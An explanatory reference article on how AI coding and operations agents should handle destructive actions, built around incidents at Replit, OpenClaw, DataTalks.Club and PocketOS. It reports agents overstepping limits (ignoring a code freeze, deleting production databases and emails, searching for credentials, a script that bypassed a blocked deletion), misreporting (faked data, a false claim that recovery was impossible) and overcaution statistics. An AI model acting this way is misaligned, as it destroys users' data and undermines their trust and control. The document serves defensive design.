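# Refusal and confirmation design for AI assistants with write access to production systems

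## Write access, destructive requests and what an assistant can do with them

An AI assistant has *write access* when it can change or delete data, code or infrastructure, not just read it. For example, an assistant needs write access to cancel a customer's order, but only read access to look it up. Refusal and confirmation design covers whether the assistant should go ahead with such a change, ask a question first, wait for a person's approval or decline.

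A *production system* is the live system that real users and their data depend on, such as the web shop that takes customers' payments. Software teams usually keep it separate from a development copy, where programmers write changes, and a staging copy, where they rehearse those changes. If somebody deletes the order table in staging, a colleague can reload it in a morning, but the same command in production can remove orders that exist nowhere else. Even with separate copies, a program under test may connect to the production database, and a delete command looks the same in both places.

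### How an assistant gets write access

A language model on its own only produces text. The *harness* is the software around the model that runs its commands, stores its context and applies permission rules. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that turns text into action. The model proposes a shell command, a file edit or a call to another program. The harness runs it and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step, until the turn ends. The model and harness together are called an agent. Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, is a harness for the company's Claude models.

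The harness can reach a live system by several routes. A shell is a text window for typing commands, and an agent with a shell can normally do whatever the account that started it can do. An API token is a secret string that a program sends to an online service in place of a password, and the service accepts any request that carries it, within the token's limits. A cloud role is a named bundle of permissions at a provider such as Amazon or Google, so an agent that takes on a database administrator's role can delete databases. A tool connection gives the model a set of functions, such as "create ticket" and "delete record". Many such connections use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic created and later gave to the Linux Foundation, as Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* recounts. With a tool connection, somebody has at least listed the possible actions in advance,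 which nobody has done for a shell.

The standard advice on access is *least privilege*, which means giving an account or program only the access its task needs. The glossary entry *least privilege* from NIST, the US standards institute, applies the principle to users and to processes acting on their behalf, which include AI agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account.

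*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports a survey in which 56.1% of software practitioners said they would never grant an agent root or sudo access, which means full control of a machine. Only 23.4% said the same of deletion, so most did not rule out letting an agent delete things. The hard part is deciding under what conditions to allow it.

### Why a wrong action differs from a wrong answer

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, call a chatbot's failure informational and an agent's failure operational. A reader can notice an error in a chatbot's answer and discard it, but nothing an agent writes after deleting a record will restore it. Agents also take many steps, so later steps depend on any unchecked assumption made in an earlier one. An agent that proceeds despite missing information usually does so silently, which leaves no log of the assumption and no chance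 for a person to object.

A wrong answer can also do real damage, as when a manager acts on an incorrect figure in a financial report without checking it, and many actions are easy to reverse. *Never the Number* (2026), a paper on systems whose answers people take as fact, applies the same principle to answers and actions but treats actions as the worse case, because an executed action has already happened before anyone can check it.

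An assistant's answer can be judged by whether it is correct or acceptable. According to *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), judging an action also requires asking under what conditions it may acquire the authority to affect an external system. For example, a correct command to delete a database has no such authority if nobody wanted that database deleted.

### Scope, blast radius and ways back

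An assistant's authority depends first on the *scope* of the request, meaning the objects and changes it covers. "Delete the branch login-test" covers one line of development work and one deletion. "Clean up old branches" leaves open which branches count as old, and whether the user means those on a laptop or those on the server that colleagues share. Ji and colleagues call an instruction underspecified when it leaves the operation, the object or the scope unstated. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's incident log in which an agent, asked to "clean up old branches", listed the branches on the shared server, constructed a pattern to match them and issued a delete, though the user may have meant only the local ones.

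*Blast radius* is everything an action would affect if it ran, whether correctly or not. The term comes from reliability engineering, where Kang (2025), an architect at Amazon Web Services, defines it as the maximum impact of a failure. A request with a narrow scope can have a wide blast radius. If an agent restarts a shared login service, for example, the blast radius includes every application whose users sign in through it, even though the request named only one server.

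A *destructive action* deletes, overwrites or shuts down something and is hard or impossible to undo. Dropping a production table that has no backup qualifies, but removing a temporary file doesn't if the next build recreates it. Whether a command is destructive can also depend on what the operator set up beforehand. For example, *soft delete* hides deleted data immediately but keeps it recoverable for a set time. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* explains that users normally cannot undo the deletion of a stored object, but with the feature on they can restore it until a retention period ends. Soft delete should be enabled well before it is needed because, according to Google Cloud's *soft delete* documentation, the setting can take up to 30 seconds to propagate, and an object deleted during that time may be permanently lost.

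A *dry run* is a mode in which a tool lists the changes it would make without making them. For example, the version-control program Git has a clean-up command that deletes untracked files, and its dry-run option prints the names of those files without deleting them.

### Four responses to a request

In another incident from Anthropic's log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a computation running on a shared cluster. The agent queried the cluster, picked the job whose name looked closest and tried to delete it. The right response to such a request depends on what the agent finds on the cluster.

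Suppose the user has exactly one job running and started it an hour ago. The assistant can act and report by cancelling the job, then telling the user which job it cancelled and how to restart it. The report shows the user any assumption the assistant made, when it may still be possible to fix a mistake.

Suppose a request could refer to any of three jobs with similar names. If only the user knows which one they meant, the assistant should ask a clarifying question that names the three jobs. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want the question to request exactly what is missing and to restate the action that will follow. If the assistant can find the missing fact by reading, such as by looking up who owns a job, it should do that before asking.

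In a third situation, the assistant can identify the job, but two colleagues are waiting for its output. The request lacks only approval of this consequence. The assistant therefore asks for *confirmation*, which means that it stops and goes on only if a person approves. It shows that person a *blast-radius statement*, a short account of what the action would change, who depends on that, and whether anyone can undo it: "This cancels job 4471; two colleagues' reports need its output, and nine hours of computing cannot be resumed." Unlike a clarifying question such as "Which of these three?", a request for confirmation can be fully answered with "yes". For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons why Claude Code stops itself. Vague or incomplete requests accounted for 13% of stops, and approval before an action for 11%.

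Finally, the job may belong to another team, and the user may have no right to cancel it. In that case the user's confirmation would not authorize the cancellation, so the assistant should decline. In a *refusal*, the assistant declines to carry out all or part of a request and says so. In a partial refusal, for example, it could cancel the user's own job, leave the other team's job running, and name the person who can decide about it.

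Ji and colleagues use a separate label, DEFER, for when an agent stops without asking a question or refusing. The agent produces an analysis, a plan or a dry-run report, then ends its turn. Nothing breaks, but the user may not realise that the assistant needs something from them.

Confirmation need not come from the model. A *permission prompt* is the message by which a tool asks a person to allow one action, such as a box that shows a shell command above an "allow" button. The harness produces it according to fixed rules. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing with rules of this kind. Under its approval setting, agents read logs freely and edit files inside the user's project directories without asking, but they must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because such a write could alter the agent's own permissions. Submitting a workflow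 always requires a yes, even from users who have turned off prompts for routine commands. (The platform also has an autopilot setting with no confirmation at all.)

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention that follows many routine permission prompts. After forty harmless file edits, for example, a person clicks "allow" on a deletion without reading the request. One remedy is to ask once about a whole plan instead of about every step. Another is an *automated approver*, a program or model separate from the working agent that allows or blocks each proposed action. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to check commands before they run. When an automated approver blocks an action, the working agent itself has not refused and may try another route.

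Models do not reliably choose the right response on their own. They carry out some hazardous requests and stop at some safe ones. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian ran seven models through 144 simulated scenarios from personnel work and infrastructure operations. In the 120 hazardous scenarios, something necessary for safe action was missing; in the 24 safe ones, the user had supplied it. An agent that refused everything would score perfectly on safety, but the researchers call such an agent broken. With no special instruction, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B stopped in 50.8% of the hazardous scenarios and carried out 91.7% of the safe ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 stopped in 61.7% and carried out only 29.2%. When GPT-4o was given a written instruction to pause before risky steps, the share of safe scenarios it carried out fell from 79.2% to 4.2% (one scenario), because it kept asking for consent the user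 had already given. With a check in the harness, outside the model's control, GPT-4o scored 90.0% on the hazardous scenarios and 91.7% on the safe ones. The exact percentages deserve little weight, since there were only 24 safe scenarios and these models are no longer new.

### Why agents take dangerous actions

Anthropic's account of auto mode gives four causes.

- Overeager behaviour: the agent has understood the goal and is working towards it, but goes further than the user would approve. One agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials.
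- Honest mistakes about blast radius: the agent treats a resource as a test copy when other people share it, or a branch as its own when it is not.
- Prompt injection: somebody has planted instructions in a file, web page or tool output, and these redirect the agent towards the attacker's aims.
- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not then see this in practice, though it tests every model for it.

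Blocking the action is the defence in all four cases, but the company tuned its automated approver to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both. This reference likewise focuses on those two causes, which can arise from an ordinary request without an attacker or a hidden motive.

An *overeager action* is an action outside the scope of a harmless request, taken in an attempt to help. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to tidy a folder that holds some obvious rubbish and an old-looking file with the only copy of the production passwords. An overeager agent deletes both, whereas a careful one deletes the rubbish and asks about the file. The paper's formal definition ignores the agent's reasoning and covers any action that the request did not authorise, explicitly or implicitly, and that changed something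 or read from a listed sensitive location. Many honest mistakes therefore count as overeager actions too, and it is often impossible to tell from a log of commands whether an agent made a mistake or overstepped in trying to help. The distinction matters because clearer limits on the request help against overstepping, while an agent that has mistaken production for staging needs a way to check which environment it is in.

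### When a pause is worth its cost

When an agent pauses to ask a question, a person must stop other work and read it, and an agent that pauses at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that made it useful. Most of those pauses would also be unnecessary. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, as rated by Claude judging each call in isolation.

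A rough rule, which is this text's own simplification and comes from none of the works above, is to pause when

p × L × (1 − r) × d > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if it is, r the share of that loss that someone can recover, d the chance that the check catches the error, and c the cost of pausing. Without a pause the expected loss is p × L × (1 − r). A check removes the fraction d of it. The left side is therefore what the pause saves on average, and the right side is what it costs. All the numbers below are illustrative.

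For the deletion of a production database with no backup, let p be 0.01, L $500,000, r 0 and d 0.5. The pause saves an average of 0.01 × 500,000 × 1 × 0.5 = $2,500. If an engineer costs $100 an hour and needs six minutes to read the request, c is $10, so the pause saves 250 times what it costs. It would still save more than it costs if the chance of error were one in 20,000. If the check caught only 13.6% of errors, the share of dangerous commands that people caught in Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the pause would still save an average of $680.

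Now suppose the agent is editing a source file under version control, which keeps earlier saved versions. The edit is more likely to be wrong, with p = 0.05, and a bad edit destroys $200 worth of work, but the team can restore 99% of it (r = 0.99). With d again at 0.5, the pause saves 0.05 × 200 × 0.01 × 0.5 = $0.05, or about two seconds of the same engineer's time, so the agent should make the edit and report it. If the edit overwrites changes that nobody has saved to the version history, however, r falls to 0 and the saving rises to $5, enough to justify a quick look.

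The rule treats each pause as separate, which makes frequent pausing look better than it is, because every needless prompt lowers d for the prompts that follow. It also relies on averages, and a small company may not survive a single bad outcome. A harder problem is who estimates the values, since an agent that has mistaken production for staging will set L close to zero, and the rule will then favour going ahead. For this reason, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian would have the operator's policy specify which actions count as high-impact for each tool, rather than let the model guess from the wording of a request.

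## Replit in July 2025: a code freeze that existed only as an instruction

A written policy on high-impact actions gives little protection if only the model applies it. Jason Lemkin found this out in July 2025 on Replit, a browser-based platform where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent, a practice nicknamed vibe coding. Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software founders. According to a Fast Company interview quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he wanted the agent to build a front end for a database of business contacts.

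The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) follows his posts on X. At first he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, though three and a half days of work had added $607.70 to his $25 monthly plan. Then he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and reports. TechTarget says the serious trouble began on 17 July, the eighth day of the project.

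A code freeze is a period, often just before a launch, when nobody on a software team may change the code. Teams often enforce it with a setting that makes the shared repository reject changes. Fortune reports that Lemkin's was a "code and action freeze", a name that suggests it covered commands as well as code. It consisted of written instructions. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company's Entire Database and Lies About it*, a directive file prohibited further changes without explicit permission, and another rule required the agent to show all proposed changes first.

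LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reports from Lemkin's screenshots that the agent nevertheless ran "npm run db:push" without asking. A script with that name usually changes a database's structure to match the one described in the code, which can mean dropping tables, though the name gives no sign of this. The agent reported that the lost records covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

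Most of what the public knows about the agent's reasons also comes from its messages. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had seen empty query results, "panicked instead of thinking" and assumed the push would be safe. The agent also rated the severity of its actions at 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. A model can produce a plausible confession without a reliable record of what led to the command. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's own account is not enough evidence to settle a claim about its conduct.

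### A false statement about recovery

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of the data. Lemkin then reported that the rollback had worked. (The Fast Company interview credits Replit with the recovery, while Fortune says that Lemkin recovered the data manually.)

Replit's quick-start guide, quoted in The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* (2025), already said that a rollback reverses database changes. According to SaaStr's account of the incident, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the agent had no access to that documentation. A rollback could reverse database changes because Neon, which supplied the databases behind Replit's apps, kept a history of all data changes, typically for up to seven days, and Replit could rewind a database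 to any point in that window.

SaaStr writes that the agent's false claim that the operation could not be reversed nearly prevented the recovery. If Lemkin had believed it until the history expired, recovery might have become impossible. Analytics India Magazine repeated the claim to its readers. Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing what he knew by then, he would have challenged it.

### Why the freeze did not hold

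An *instruction* is text that a model reads and may follow. An *enforced limit* is a check or a missing permission, in a component the model cannot change, that makes a forbidden command fail. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction, so it could make a forbidden command less likely but could not block one. When the model generated "npm run db:push", the harness ran it and the database accepted it. The command would have returned an error if the database account had been read-only.

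Replit gave Lemkin no way to enforce the code freeze beyond instructing the agent to observe it. SaaStr says enforcing a true freeze was "simply impossible" within the platform's architecture at the time. Lemkin posted the same complaint on 20 July, and by his account the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

The agent was also working on live data. In the opening lines of its announcement of a later fix, reproduced by PulseAugur, Replit says that its apps had until then used a single database for both development and live customer data. SaaStr admits it had never imagined this. So even a user who thought the agent was only experimenting was exposing the real records.

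### What Replit changed

On 20 July Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". His engineers had begun to roll out automatic separation of development and production databases. He promised to make the agent search Replit's documentation and to add a planning mode in which it could not change the project. He also pointed users to one-click restore from backups, and promised a refund and a postmortem (NDTV, 2025).

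The changes arrived over several weeks. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separate databases as a beta feature. On 1 August, Replit (2025) announced that the agent could consult its documentation and that a redesigned database screen made it easier to tell development from production. Replit's *September 5, 2025* (2025), another changelog, lists the launch of Plan mode, in which users can discuss and outline work without the agent changing any code.

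Separating the development and production databases does the most to prevent a repeat. According to *Development and production* in Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. If an agent now ignored a freeze and ran the same push from its workspace, it would damage the development database but not the customers' records.

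The agent can still change the production database indirectly. If it deletes a column in development, publishing the app deletes that column from the live database too. Before publishing, Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app against a migrated copy of production, and waits for approval. The user has to read the warnings carefully. For example, if someone renames a table and doesn't confirm the rename when Replit asks, the table's data is lost. The documentation's promise also covers only the production database that Replit manages, not any outside database the user has connected to the app.

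Plan mode is a weaker answer to Lemkin's complaint. It lets a user keep talking to the agent during a freeze, but SaaStr doubted it would enforce one. If a user switches back to the ordinary building mode to fix one bug, they again depend on the agent to leave everything else alone. The separate databases protect the data during a freeze, but not the code.

### OpenClaw in February 2026: the rule that disappeared

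Lemkin's agent could still cite the freeze after breaking it, but in a later case the agent seems to have lost the instruction altogether. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a Mac mini in her home and could execute commands on her email account. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox, and added "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

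The agent began deleting emails from Yue's real inbox. Willison (2026) describes her screenshot, in which one command carries the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but it kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer to do it. TechBriefly puts the loss at more than 200 emails. Ending the program on the machine works whether or not the model follows a stop message, which is just another instruction in the chat.

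Yue's explanation was *compaction*, the automatic summarising of a conversation that has grown too long. The process can lose a rule in the following way. (The numbers are illustrative.)

1. At each step the harness sends the model the conversation so far, including the user's instruction and the results of earlier commands. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window.
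2. Every search adds more email. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens, or word fragments, and a batch of 20 emails takes 10,000. A test inbox of 60 emails uses 30,000 tokens, so the instruction stays in view. A large inbox fills the window after 400 emails.
3. Before the window overflows, the harness has a model summarise the older part of the conversation and replaces the original with the summary. If 150,000 tokens become 3,000, only 2% of the length remains.
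4. The instruction sits in the oldest part and takes up a few words. A summary such as "The user wants to clear old email; these senders are on the keep list; messages before 15 February remain" describes the work well and omits the need for approval.
5. The model chooses its next command from the summary and the most recent messages. Nothing tells it that a condition is missing, so deletion follows naturally from the stated goal. The harness runs the command because it never stored the rule separately.

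The screenshot fits this account. The agent's comments still mentioned a keep list, so some of its sorting had apparently survived even though the condition was lost. Weeks of success on the test inbox did not reveal the problem, because a small inbox may never trigger compaction.

But the diagnosis is Yue's own, and CoClaw, a website about OpenClaw, cautions that the published material does not independently confirm it. Yue was not certain of it. In a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find beforehand and might have missed one. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes the diagnosis to her and says only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails.

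One fix is to keep the rule outside the text that gets summarised, for example in a file that the harness adds to every request. If Yue's diagnosis is right, that would have kept her rule in the model's context. It would probably not have saved Lemkin's database, because his rule was already in a directive file. An enforced limit would have helped in both cases. Yue's task required only reading, and with Gmail's read-only permission the agent could have made its suggestions but not deleted any messages.

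### Are written rules worthless?

Lemkin asked how anyone could use a tool in production "if it ignores all orders". Written rules can still affect what an agent does. Yue's agent waited for approval for weeks while, by her account, the rule was still in its context. In Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's simulations, a written instruction to pause also changed GPT-4o's behaviour, if anything too much. Qu and colleagues measured how stating the scope in the prompt affects coding agents.

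An agent gets many chances to break a rule. Suppose a written rule holds in 999 of every 1,000 situations that test it, and that each situation is independent. Over 1,000 such situations, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Someone can later correct a breach of a code style rule, but no one can restore customer records after an agent deletes the only copy. A rule that must never fail therefore needs enforcement outside the model.

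Enforced limits, however, are crude. A read-only account blocks a harmless correction as firmly as a deletion, and it cannot implement a rule such as "fix obvious typing errors but leave anything a customer wrote". Written instructions can cover that kind of judgement, including in cases nobody listed in advance. It makes sense to use both, and to reserve enforced limits for the few actions where a mistake would be intolerable.

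A harness can also store confirmations outside the conversation. In Hua and colleagues' design, it records each approval as a separate piece of data tied to one exact action, so a user's approval of an email to Alice does not cover a changed message or another recipient. The researchers built this to detect broken promises afterwards and pay compensation, but a harness could apply the same check before it runs a command, and no summary of the conversation could then erase the approval requirement. Their results also show how hard it is to audit permissions that exist only in conversation. Across three sets of test tasks, their system found a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% when they changed the harness to record authorisations and security-relevant actions explicitly.

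### What the agent should have said

Lemkin's freeze allowed changes with his explicit permission, so the right response was to stop and ask for confirmation. First the agent should have checked which database the command would reach. Then it could have written something like this:

> "The contact queries are returning no rows, and I don't yet know why. I haven't changed anything, because your freeze requires your permission. The fix I would try is `npm run db:push`, which alters the database structure and could delete tables. This app has only one database, so the push could delete your live contacts, and I haven't confirmed that we could restore them. I recommend that I keep investigating with read-only queries and that you not approve the push until we have a backup."

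This message includes the rule that stopped the work and a safe way to continue, both of which also belong in a useful refusal. Lemkin also learns from it that the database is shared, which is the fact he most needed and did not have.

The agent's message after the deletion mattered almost as much. It had no basis for saying recovery was impossible. It should have stopped making changes, reported the exact command and the time it ran, and written: "I don't know whether Replit's rollback covers databases. Please check the checkpoint history or contact Replit's support now, because older versions may expire."

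## DataTalks.Club in 2026: a Terraform command that deleted a live course platform

Replit's agent disobeyed an instruction to ask first. Seven months later, the founder of DataTalks.Club, Alexey Grigorev, knew a deletion command was about to run and allowed it because he thought it would delete something else. DataTalks.Club offers free online courses in data engineering and machine learning, and Grigorev himself teaches Terraform. Almost everything known about the case comes from him. His *How I Dropped Our Production Database* gives a timeline of the night, and Rootly's later interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, adds what he told the agent and what he was thinking.

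### How Terraform decides what to create and delete

Terraform is a program for managing infrastructure from written files, called the *configuration*. A user describes the servers, databases and networks they want, each called a *resource*, and Terraform creates them at a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). It keeps a record, the *state*, of which real object belongs to each resource in the configuration.

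When someone runs "terraform apply", Terraform compares the configuration with the state. According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, Terraform creates resources that are in the configuration but have no real object in the state, and destroys resources that are in the state but no longer in the configuration. It also updates resources whose settings have changed.

Terraform needs the state because it can't always identify the resources it manages from the cloud account alone. According to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, early prototypes used tags for this, but some resources and providers don't support them. Terraform now checks real objects before it plans a change, but only those listed in the state. By default, the state is a file in the folder where the user ran Terraform, so it stays behind when they change laptops.

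Suppose an online shop's configuration describes one database and one server. The live ones have the identifiers db-17 and srv-04.

| Situation | State lists | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old laptop | db-17, srv-04 | terraform apply | Nothing changes |
| New laptop, no state file | Nothing | terraform apply | Terraform creates duplicates, db-88 and srv-91 |
| New laptop, after the duplicates appear | db-88, srv-91 | terraform destroy | The duplicates go and the shop stays up |
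| New laptop, after someone copies the old state file over the new one | db-17, srv-04 | terraform destroy | The live shop goes and the duplicates keep running |

"terraform destroy" deletes every resource in the state. In the last two rows, the user types the same command in the same folder, with the same configuration. Limiting the command to the database wouldn't help either, because Terraform uses the state to determine which real database to destroy.

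### The night of 26 February

Grigorev was using Claude Code to move the website of a second community, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. The agent advised him to set up a separate Terraform project. He overruled it and added the site to the project that ran the DataTalks.Club course platform, so that the two could share a private network. He estimates the saving at perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

He started at about 10 pm on a new laptop. The agent ran Terraform's preview and reported that it needed to create a hundred resources, when he expected five or six. He had turned off permission prompts, so the agent was applying the changes while he was still wondering about the number. He stopped it and found that the number was so high because the state file was on his old computer, and not in S3, Amazon's online storage service, as he had assumed. By then Terraform had created some duplicates.

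Grigorev asked the agent to identify the duplicates with the AWS command-line tool and delete only those. He told Rootly that he also explicitly told it to leave production alone and show him the list first. While the agent worked, he archived the Terraform folder on the old computer, transferred it and pointed the agent to it so that it could compare the new resources with the old ones. The agent unpacked the archive and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform.

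The agent then wrote that it could not finish the deletion the same way and would run "terraform destroy" instead, which would be "cleaner and simpler". This made sense to Grigorev because Terraform had created the duplicates. He says in his post-mortem he didn't stop the agent, and in the interview he remembers thinking "Let's nuke it". At around 11 pm, the command deleted the database, the private network, the load balancers and the cluster that ran the application. He found out when the course site stopped loading.

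### Recovering the data

Grigorev was calm at first, because AWS backed up the database every night at 2 am and he could restore that backup and lose less than a day of data. But the backups had disappeared too. Grigorev had not known that deleting a database on AWS also deletes its automated backups by default. AWS documents this in *DeleteDBInstance*, the reference page for the deletion request, which also says that *snapshots* (copies of the database at one moment) made by hand are kept.

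He paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill, and got a reply in about 40 minutes. The support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows, and the platform stored two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

Counting on such a rescue would be unwise. The reference page says that nobody can recover the automated backups after a deletion, but AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* tells customers to contact support immediately because recovery "might be possible" for up to six days. Under the earlier rule for when to pause, Grigorev had assumed that he could recover nearly all of the loss (r close to 1). After the deletion, r depended on a copy he didn't know existed.

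### What a preview would have shown

Terraform's dry-run command is "terraform plan". HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* explains that adding the option "-destroy" previews what Terraform would delete. The sample output in HashiCorp's *Destroy infrastructure* lists a server and a network, each with a minus sign and its settings, and ends with "Plan: 0 to add, 0 to change, 2 to destroy." An ordinary "terraform destroy" prints the same plan, warns that there is no undo and waits for the user to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline describes the command that wiped the platform as an "auto-approve" command, meaning one that runs without waiting for that "yes".

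A preview would probably have alerted him. He expected to delete some leftover duplicates, but the plan would have listed the whole course platform. He had stopped the agent an hour earlier because of an unexpected count. But counts aren't always enough. In the shop example, both destroy plans end with "2 to destroy", and only a reader who knows that db-17 is the live database can tell them apart.

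Replacements are another risk, because Terraform cannot make some changes to an existing resource without destroying it and creating a new one. Talk Python, a programming podcast, repeats a second-hand story in which an AI tool slightly renamed a production database and Terraform treated the rename as a deletion and a creation, so the database was deleted. People made this mistake before they had AI agents. Pavan K (2018), in *prevent deletion of my rds instance created by modules*, told a Terraform mailing list that his team had lost a production database when someone accidentally applied a change of this kind.

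Even a correct plan leaves out much of the blast radius. It lists resources and their settings, and has no line for the people who use them. Participants in the current data engineering course were working through its final modules when the platform went down, which Terraform had no way of knowing. Nor does the plan spell out what happens to the backups. At best a reader finds a backup setting among dozens of others and has to know what follows from it. Grigorev could have read the whole plan carefully, seen that the database was about to go, and still expected to restore it from the previous night's backup. (A trial run in a copy of the system can reveal some effects that a plan omits.)

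A plan can also go out of date. A plan made before the agent unpacked the archive would have listed only duplicates, and the command would still have deleted production a few minutes later. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that other changes in the meantime can alter a plan's final effect, so users should check the final plan again before applying it. They can also save the plan to a file and have Terraform execute that file, so that the approval applies only to the exact changes the person reviewed.

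A Terraform plan works as a safeguard only if somebody who understands the consequences reads it before the command runs. The first plan of the evening accurately showed what Terraform would do, but the agent applied it before Grigorev understood it. Grigorev writes that he had removed the last safety layer by delegating the plan, apply and destroy steps.

Nolan (2026) points out in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that Claude Code lets users require permission for particular actions. But if the prompt had shown only "terraform destroy", Grigorev would probably have clicked "allow" even without approval fatigue, because he already knew the command and agreed with it. He lacked a list of what the command would delete.

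One founder quoted in Hindustan Times' *Claude AI wipes German founder's production database, Indian-origin peer slams 'childish' prompt* mocked Grigorev for telling Claude to destroy his infrastructure and then complaining that it did. By Grigorev's account, however, the agent proposed the command, and he accepted it as a way to delete duplicates. His request covered the duplicates and nothing else. The agent was also better placed than he was to notice the problem, because it had unpacked the archive itself and he had asked to see a list before any deletion. It could have produced that list with "terraform plan -destroy" and then written:

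> "I can't delete some of the duplicates through the AWS tool. `terraform destroy` would remove them, but it deletes everything in the state file, which I just replaced with the one from your archive. The preview now lists your live course database for deletion. I haven't run the command, and I don't know whether the backups would survive it. I recommend leaving the remaining duplicates running until you have checked the list below."

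Leaving a few duplicates running overnight would have cost very little.

### Deletion protection and final snapshots

Two settings could have blocked the deletion of the database even after Grigorev had agreed to the command.

The first is part of Terraform. If a user adds the rule "prevent_destroy" to a resource in the configuration, Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy that resource. HashiCorp notes that "terraform destroy" won't run at all while such a resource exists, and advises using the rule sparingly because it also blocks some legitimate changes. With this rule on the database, Grigorev would have kept the network and the load balancers as well, because Terraform would have rejected the whole plan. However, the rule exists only in the configuration, so if someone deletes the database's entry there, this also deletes the rule, and the next apply can destroy the database.

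The second is deletion protection at AWS, which makes the database service itself refuse the deletion request. AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018) says that the protection applies in the web console, the command-line tool and the API, which other programs use to send requests. Terraform uses the API, so it would have received an error and the data would have survived. The site might still have gone down, because this setting protects only the database and Terraform could have deleted the parts around it.

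AWS turns deletion protection on by default for databases created in the web console. It is off by default for databases created through Terraform, according to OpenFabr's copy of the settings reference. The console also makes people type "delete me" before it deletes a database, but the API has no such step. An agent working through Terraform therefore faces fewer obstacles than a person using the console, unless someone has added them.

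Either error would also have alerted Grigorev and the agent to the underlying mistake, because a refusal to delete the production database during a cleanup of duplicates is strong evidence that the wrong state file is in use. An agent with enough access could still remove either protection and try again. Grigorev told Rootly about a Twitter post in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex was blocked from running a deletion command and wrote a Python script that deleted the files anyway. These settings work best against honest mistakes, and they depend on the agent stopping when it gets the error.

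A *final snapshot* is a copy that AWS makes just before it deletes a database. With one, Grigorev could have restored the data himself without waiting a day for support, though the outage would still have happened. AWS makes a final snapshot unless the deletion request turns it off. Support told Grigorev that the request was to delete everything, which suggests that his configuration skipped the snapshot. This setting is easy to get wrong. In 2018, Pavan K found that a ready-made Terraform module for AWS databases skipped the final snapshot by default. AWS's *Retaining automated backups* recommends taking one even when the customer keeps the automated backups, because those eventually expire, unlike the final snapshot.

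### What Grigorev changed

Grigorev stopped letting agents run commands or write files in his Terraform work. An agent may still generate a plan, but he reviews it and runs the commands himself. Every change now gets a knowledgeable review, but the agent saves him less time. The review also depends on his judgement late at night, and he told Rootly that he probably still has too much confidence in his Terraform skills.

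His other changes don't depend on anyone paying attention. He moved the state to S3, so a new laptop no longer starts with an empty record. He turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and gave the new website its own Terraform project, as the agent had originally suggested. He also set up backups outside Terraform's control and kept earlier versions in case someone deletes the current ones.

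Each night a job now builds a new database from the latest backup, runs a simple query to check that it works, and stops the database to save money. The job also deletes the previous night's copy, so one recent database is always ready to start. Before the incident, he had assumed his backups would restore but had never fully tested this.

At the time of the interview, both projects still shared one AWS account. Grigorev said that with a larger team he would put development and production in separate accounts, so that an agent working on one could not reach the other, but he considered this too much overhead for one person.

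## PocketOS in April 2026: one token, no confirmation step and backups on the same volume

Grigorev had decided against separate accounts for development and production. PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, had a separate staging environment in April 2026. An agent working in staging still deleted the production database, because a file on the same machine held a token that worked for both.

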